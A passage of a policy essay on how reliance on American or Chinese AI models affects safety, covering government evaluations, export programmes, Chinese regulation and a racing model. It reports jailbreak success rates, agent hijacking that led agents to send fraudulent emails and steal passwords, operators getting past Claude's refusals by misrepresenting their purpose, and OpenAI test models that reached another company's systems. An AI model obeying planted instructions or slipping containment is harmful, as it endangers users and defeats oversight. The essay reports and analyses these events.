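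The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a larger evaluation in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models, and in a simulated office they sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

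The agency had a political stake in the comparison. In the announcement, Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", 11 weeks after his remark about getting Chinese developers addicted. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own computers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted, so it did not test any filters on DeepSeek's own service. That is the right test for a foreign company that downloads the model, but it may be too harsh for someone using DeepSeek's app. A gap of 94% to 8% is too large for political bias to explain easily, and the Cisco result supports the same conclusion.

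Chinese safeguards looked better the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with American ones with their filters on, as ordinary customers would find them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

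But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten multi-step hacking tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to react more to the wording of a request than to the work involved. CAISI tested only unaltered copies and warned that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so its results understate how easily somebody could misuse the model. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Over a wider range of skills, it estimated that American models lead Chinese ones by about eight months.

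Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also tested the models in a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times.

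According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. The comparison of skill is therefore fair, but it cannot show whether an ordinary customer would have got more help from K3 than from an American model. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski add that K3's overall score rests on one benchmark, and that Moonshot warned that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

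The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. If so, the filters on American models may have had an unplanned effect abroad, because a developer who collects answers from a filtered model gets few worked examples in the fields the filter blocks and has to find them elsewhere. The institutes' results are compatible with this, but they would also fit a shortage of computing power or a lower priority on hacking skills at Moonshot.

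AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. According to Just Security, this was the first separate assessment of a Chinese model that AISI had published. A former State Department official wrote there that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that Commerce officials held back the results for months. Companies abroad choosing a model in that period had to rely on private tests such as Cisco's.

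### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried a different kind of safeguard for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, but kept material on general programming. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

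On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without removing specialised hacking material scored 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal thus reduced the improvement over the previous model by about a sixth. Its effect was limited because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

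Filtering dangerous text out of a model's training data has an advantage over refusals because users cannot switch it off. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models they had trained without text about biological weapons. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not reduce their general ability. The models could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering may be easier for biology than for hacking, because dangerous biological facts are easier to separate from useful ones than hacking is from programming.

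Moonshot acted about a week after China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, so it may have been anticipating its own government's rules. It did not need an American supplier to act. A rival country's developers can adopt safety measures because they fear the same harms or bad publicity as American developers do, and this counts against the idea that safety reaches China mainly through American products.

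### Values and political censorship

Suppliers also build in judgements about disputed questions. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic put 2,556 questions from two international opinion surveys to a language model and compared its answers with those of people in each country. The answers were closest to opinion in the United States and in some European and South American countries. Asking in another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers. Asking the model to take a particular country's perspective did move its answers closer to opinion there, but some of those answers repeated stereotypes.

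In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in five OpenAI models, whose answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the newer models' answers closer to those of its people for 71% to 81% of countries. These studies support the argument that American models carry American values, at least as a default that users can change. They do not show that users adopt those values, and a model's choice among fixed survey answers may differ from how it advises someone in a long conversation.

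Newer research suggests that a model's default behaviour depends on the language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarises a July 2026 study in which Anthropic compared Claude's responses in different languages. Claude tended to challenge users' assumptions in English and Russian, and to defer to users in Arabic. In Indonesian it tended to carry out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. An Indonesian official could therefore get less cautious advice than an American official would from the same model.

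Chinese models also reflect their government's limits on political speech. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That November, it tested whether models agreed with a list of the Party's talking points in several languages. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Foreign users of that model would have met little of the censorship that Chinese users did. CAISI did not run a matching test for official American narratives, so its results cannot show which country's models are more politically neutral overall.

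Users can also alter these leanings if the weights are public. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided and published the result as R1 1776.

Less obvious leanings could matter more to governments. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* tested how models advise on international crises and found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation, as other Chinese models did. But a model's nationality is a poor guide to this tendency, since in the original study of seven models, one of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also gave more escalatory advice than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. A foreign ministry that relied on any one of these models would get biased advice, and its staff might never notice.

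### One flaw in many countries

If a dependence strategy succeeded, many countries would rely on a few models and share their faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries each rely on an AI model and that any model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If every country uses a different model and the flaws are unrelated, about one country has a problem in a typical year. If all 20 use the same model, they all have a problem together about once in 20 years. The average harm per country is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, no country has a working system to lend to the others.

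Models' flaws are correlated, even across developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so choosing randomly among the three wrong ones would produce a match about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a second supplier therefore protects against flaws less than it appears to.

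Weaknesses in safeguards also spread between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found texts that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried the same texts on hosted models. The texts worked on more than 80% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, about half of those to GPT-4 and about 2% of those to Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the OpenAI models were more exposed because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, distillation can give a copy some of the original's weaknesses, and people who study the copy can use them against the original. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since then, so the percentages are out of date, but weaknesses found in one model probably still carry over to others.

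These experiments measure how much models have in common rather than harm to countries, for which direct evidence is scarce. The best example may be the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026. A reported weakness in the model's safeguards led Washington to act, and every country that used the model lost it on the same day. The repair reached everyone equally fast because Anthropic could add a new filter on its own servers. No developer can do this for an open-weight model. If someone found a serious flaw in Qwen, the base for most new adapted models, the developers of each adapted version would have to fix their own copy.

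### From test results to actual use

Laboratory tests start with harmful requests, which most users never make. A fall in refusals from 91% to 83% is therefore weak evidence of how much extra harm to expect, which depends on how many people want to do harm, how often they try again and what else they could use. Tests of downloaded weights also miss any filters that a company such as Amazon may add when it hosts a Chinese model for its customers. Meinhardt and colleagues urged policymakers to study how organisations deploy these models in practice before acting on them.

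In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the detailed work. The operators got past its refusals by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, and Anthropic's ban on selling Claude in China did not stop them either. But their requests ran through Anthropic's servers, so the company could detect the pattern and disrupt the campaign. If a group downloaded Kimi K3 and ran it on its own chips, Moonshot would have no requests to monitor.

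A supplier's own conduct can also create risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated test, had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain capable models. Good containment does not come with an imported model, but any organisation can practise it on its own computers, whichever country's model it runs.

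## Who sets safety rules when the model is foreign

A country that adopts a foreign model also accepts someone else's decisions about what the model may do. With a hosted model, the supplier makes most of those decisions and enforces them from its own servers. It lists forbidden uses in a usage policy, investigates suspicious accounts, and can change the filters at any time. Where national law permits something that the usage policy forbids, the policy prevails in practice.

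### What a dependent government can demand

A government that depends on a foreign model can still have some power over its provider. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. Italy won these changes without a comparable product of its own. But Italy could do without ChatGPT for a month in 2023 more easily than a country could do without a hosted model that its hospitals and tax offices run on.

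The European Union has since created stronger powers through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, give 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model through its API, ask for source code and, as a last resort, order the model off the market. A supplier can respond by withholding its models, as Meta did in July 2024 when it kept its image-processing Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Few companies would give up the whole European market for long, but many could ignore a country of five million people.

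A small government can test a hosted model with questions in the country's languages and write conditions into its contracts, such as advance notice of model changes. It cannot see the weights, training data or filter settings, and the supplier may change any of them after the test. With an open-weight model, testers can examine the weights for as long as they like and their results stay valid for that copy, but no supplier monitors how people use it.

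### What American export packages require

Washington could make safety a condition of the technology it promotes abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (April 2026) sets out the conditions for the Commerce Department's export programme. Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model, and Commerce will not accept open-weight models from countries of concern, which include China.

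The safety conditions are mostly about cybersecurity. Applicants have to describe their privacy and security measures and name the American standards, or comparable local ones, that those measures would meet. The notice gives two examples from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency: its Cybersecurity Framework and a catalogue of baseline security controls. Such standards would help a hospital in Nairobi control who can log in to a system, but not find out whether the model gives dangerous advice in Swahili. Applicants do not have to test how their models handle harmful requests in any language, or give buyers a right to examine the models. The notice leaves out NIST's framework for managing the risks of AI itself. NIST also includes CAISI, which tests Chinese models.

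A buyer can still ask for such tests. By November 2026, Commerce had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". That month it chose the first 33 packages from 78 applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that a second phase, open from 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full stack. Some of those deals might therefore not include a security layer.

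Washington imposes stricter rules on chips, mainly to keep them out of Chinese hands. On 23 November it agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, two thirds of them for data centres that American companies run. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Qatar accepted identity checks on customers and limits on physical and remote access to the chips, and American officials will monitor compliance. The announcement contains nothing about what Qatar's own users may do with the models that run on the chips.

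The November rule that makes overseas data centres check their customers extends American oversight further. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing under American export controls. This is the clearest case of an American security practice spreading through dependence, and it relies on chips of a quality that most countries cannot get elsewhere.

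### Chinese rules for Chinese models

China wrote its own rules for generative AI while American developers did not officially serve the country. The Cyberspace Administration issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the regulator. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 filings by the end of 2025. Providers are legally responsible for what their models produce, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content.

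China's 2023 measures require content that upholds "core socialist values", and a technical standard from February 2024 turned this and other requirements into tests. Developers must assemble at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. On separate question sets, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard also told companies building on another company's model to choose one that the authorities had registered. In practice, this kept foreign models out of public chatbots, along with any safeguards American suppliers had built into them, even if those suppliers had wanted to sell in China.

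Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy. The only guidance on malware and biological or chemical weapons is a general instruction to pay attention to them, with no pass mark. These priorities may help explain why Z.ai's GLM-5.2 carried out multi-step hacking tasks in CAISI's tests.

A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is closer to Western concerns. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It covers the misuse of AI for weapons, the loss of human control and how flaws in an open-source model spread to everything built on it. Compliance is voluntary. Some of these ideas clearly spread between countries without product sales. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although neither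 OpenAI nor Anthropic sold its models in China.

China still has no single national AI law. The cabinet put comprehensive legislation on its agenda for 2026, and on 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission said the government would speed up the work, Caixin reported. The law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, officials also plan safety standards that apply from the development stage, but the reports give no timetable. That would be a substantial change, because the filing system covers only services offered to the public, so a laboratory can currently train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything.

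China's filing rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Kenyan company that downloads Qwen gets a model that Alibaba trained partly to satisfy Chinese regulators, but neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government supervises what the company does with it.

### Does use bring influence over the rules?

Beijing has also started to write rules for other countries. In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes them all as Global South countries, including Russia. Xi promised to help them build their own capacity and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. An accompanying plan covers joint work on standards and safety governance, according to LexisNexis China's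 *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026).

By November, China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to its regulators. Of these, 29 cover general matters such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 apply to particular industries. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) also describes a guideline that China developed with several other countries on risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. As a state news agency, Xinhua has an incentive to report a large number, and the total does not show how many foreign companies apply the standards.

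Chatham House argues that Beijing's effort to lead on AI governance would have little influence without Chinese models that people abroad want to use. The same reasoning gives the United States a safety argument for keeping its foreign customers. The supplier of a hosted American model can filter harmful requests, spot criminals among its users and fix a flaw everywhere at once, but it loses these abilities when customers leave for open-weight models. Former American officials think this is already a danger. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the secretary of commerce, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, after Washington restricted Anthropic's models.

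The argument is sound for filters and monitoring, which end when the service ends, but much weaker for laws and standards. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil all depend on American chips, but that did not keep them from becoming founding members of WAICO, a Chinese organisation for setting AI rules. In November, the Commerce Department placed the same three among the five countries whose chip imports need additional licences, citing the risk of diversion. Chinese models seem to have just as little influence on the rules American companies follow. By mid-July, American companies on OpenRouter were sending more than half of their tokens to Chinese models, and there is no sign that they follow Chinese content rules as a result.

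Market access seems to matter more than a model's popularity in determining who sets the rules. The customer's side set them in Italy, the EU and China. Italy and the EU changed or constrained what American suppliers do because the suppliers wanted to sell there, and China excluded suppliers that had not registered.

WAICO may have more influence through training. Beijing announced 5,000 places on AI courses for developing countries over five years, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or at most about 34 a year for each founding member. In a ministry with no AI specialists, even a few officials who learned to assess models in China could shape how their country assesses them.

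### Skill, haste and the racing model

Critics of dependence worry that a country that buys every model from abroad will lack specialists. It has few laboratories where people learn how models fail, and its officials may come to accept the supplier's word. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staff who can test and operate models cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and a finance ministry can easily postpone that spending while the imported product works. But a dependent country can still develop these skills. Singapore, which has no frontier developer, took part in the ten-language tests of French and American models, and its government now bases its own national model on Qwen.

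The danger may be greatest when dependence ends suddenly, because governments and companies then want a replacement quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser list several responses to the June 2026 directive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence, but nobody can build a model that quickly, so the directive could only have affected the release dates and the advertising. An earlier release could still matter for safety if it cut short the final tests, though there is no public evidence that it did.

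*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure to hurry when several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution finishes first, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

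Suppose that the teams know one another's skill, and that the best team leads the next one by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own caution to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e)s. It will stay behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford caution of Δ/e, or full caution if Δ/e is greater than 1. Any more would tempt the runner-up to overtake. With invented numbers:

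| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 70% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, halving the leading team's lead increases the danger as much as doubling the enmity between teams. Extra teams can also increase the danger, and it grows when teams know more about one another's abilities.

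The dependence strategy could lengthen or shorten the leader's lead. If cheap imports discouraged a rival's developers, the lead would grow and the leader could be more cautious. If those developers learned from the imported model, the lead would shrink. A cutoff would probably increase enmity. Washington restricted a dangerous capability partly for safety, and the restriction gave China another reason to build it. Reuters' sources described Chinese officials as deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said the country needs its own Mythos.

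The model is a simplification, with one race, one winner and one disaster that hurts everybody. In practice, companies release new AI models every few months and lose customers when those models misbehave, so they have some reason to be cautious. Moonshot, a close competitor, gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability for safety. The direction of the result is still plausible wherever a small delay can make a developer lose its position, though the probabilities in the table are not forecasts.

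### When a delay looks like a threat

A supplier that follows the release-just-ahead rule has to release new models promptly, because the exported model loses its appeal once a domestic one catches up. Safety sometimes requires delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay in release would use up between a quarter and a half of an American lead of three to five months. An export model deliberately kept only a month or two ahead could lose its whole advantage.

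A supplier committed to the strategy would then be tempted to exempt the export version from the pause, leaving foreign customers with a less thoroughly tested model. It could avoid this by exporting only models that had been in use at home for several months, long enough for many flaws to be found. That works when the supplier is years ahead, but if its lead is only three to five months, a model that has spent four months on the home market may already be no better than a rival's.

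Withdrawing a model creates a different problem, since a user who loses access cannot easily tell a safety recall from a threat. The Commerce Department named no specific concern in its June 2026 order, which applied only to foreigners. Four days later, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Such a list would reassure the governments on it, but it would confirm to everyone else that access depended on relations with Washington as well as on the model's flaws. A government that wanted a place would have a reason to offer something for it.

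Outside testers could make a recall more credible. If Washington had shown the Amazon researchers' findings to the safety institutes in London and Tokyo, and the institutes had confirmed the flaw, allied governments would have had independent grounds to accept the shutdown. A supplier that cares about safety should therefore want its customers to have good testers. But people who can test a frontier model can usually also run and adapt an open-weight one, so having them makes it easier for a country to stop relying on the supplier.

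### Possible limits on Chinese models

China may soon face the same difficulty as a supplier. Potkin (2026) reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Reuters, 7 July) that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two of the three anonymous sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offences and limiting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. The restrictions might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

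Nobody has published a draft, but Potkin points to a May discussion among Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to withhold the most sensitive frontier models from public release or limit them to domestic use. Washington treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 similarly in June, but the Chinese proposal would set the categories in advance.

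The talks did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights 20 days after the report. In October China proposed a narrower measure, a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. Broad limits would weaken Beijing's pitch to poorer countries that Chinese models are a development tool anyone can use, as Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* noted. Beijing would also find it hard to persuade WAICO's members that a restriction was purely about safety, because it promised in July to help them build their own capacity.

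If Beijing limited future releases, Singapore and Rio de Janeiro could keep using their Qwen-based models. But they could no longer count on Alibaba to publish a safer successor, and would need their own staff to find and fix flaws in the version they kept.
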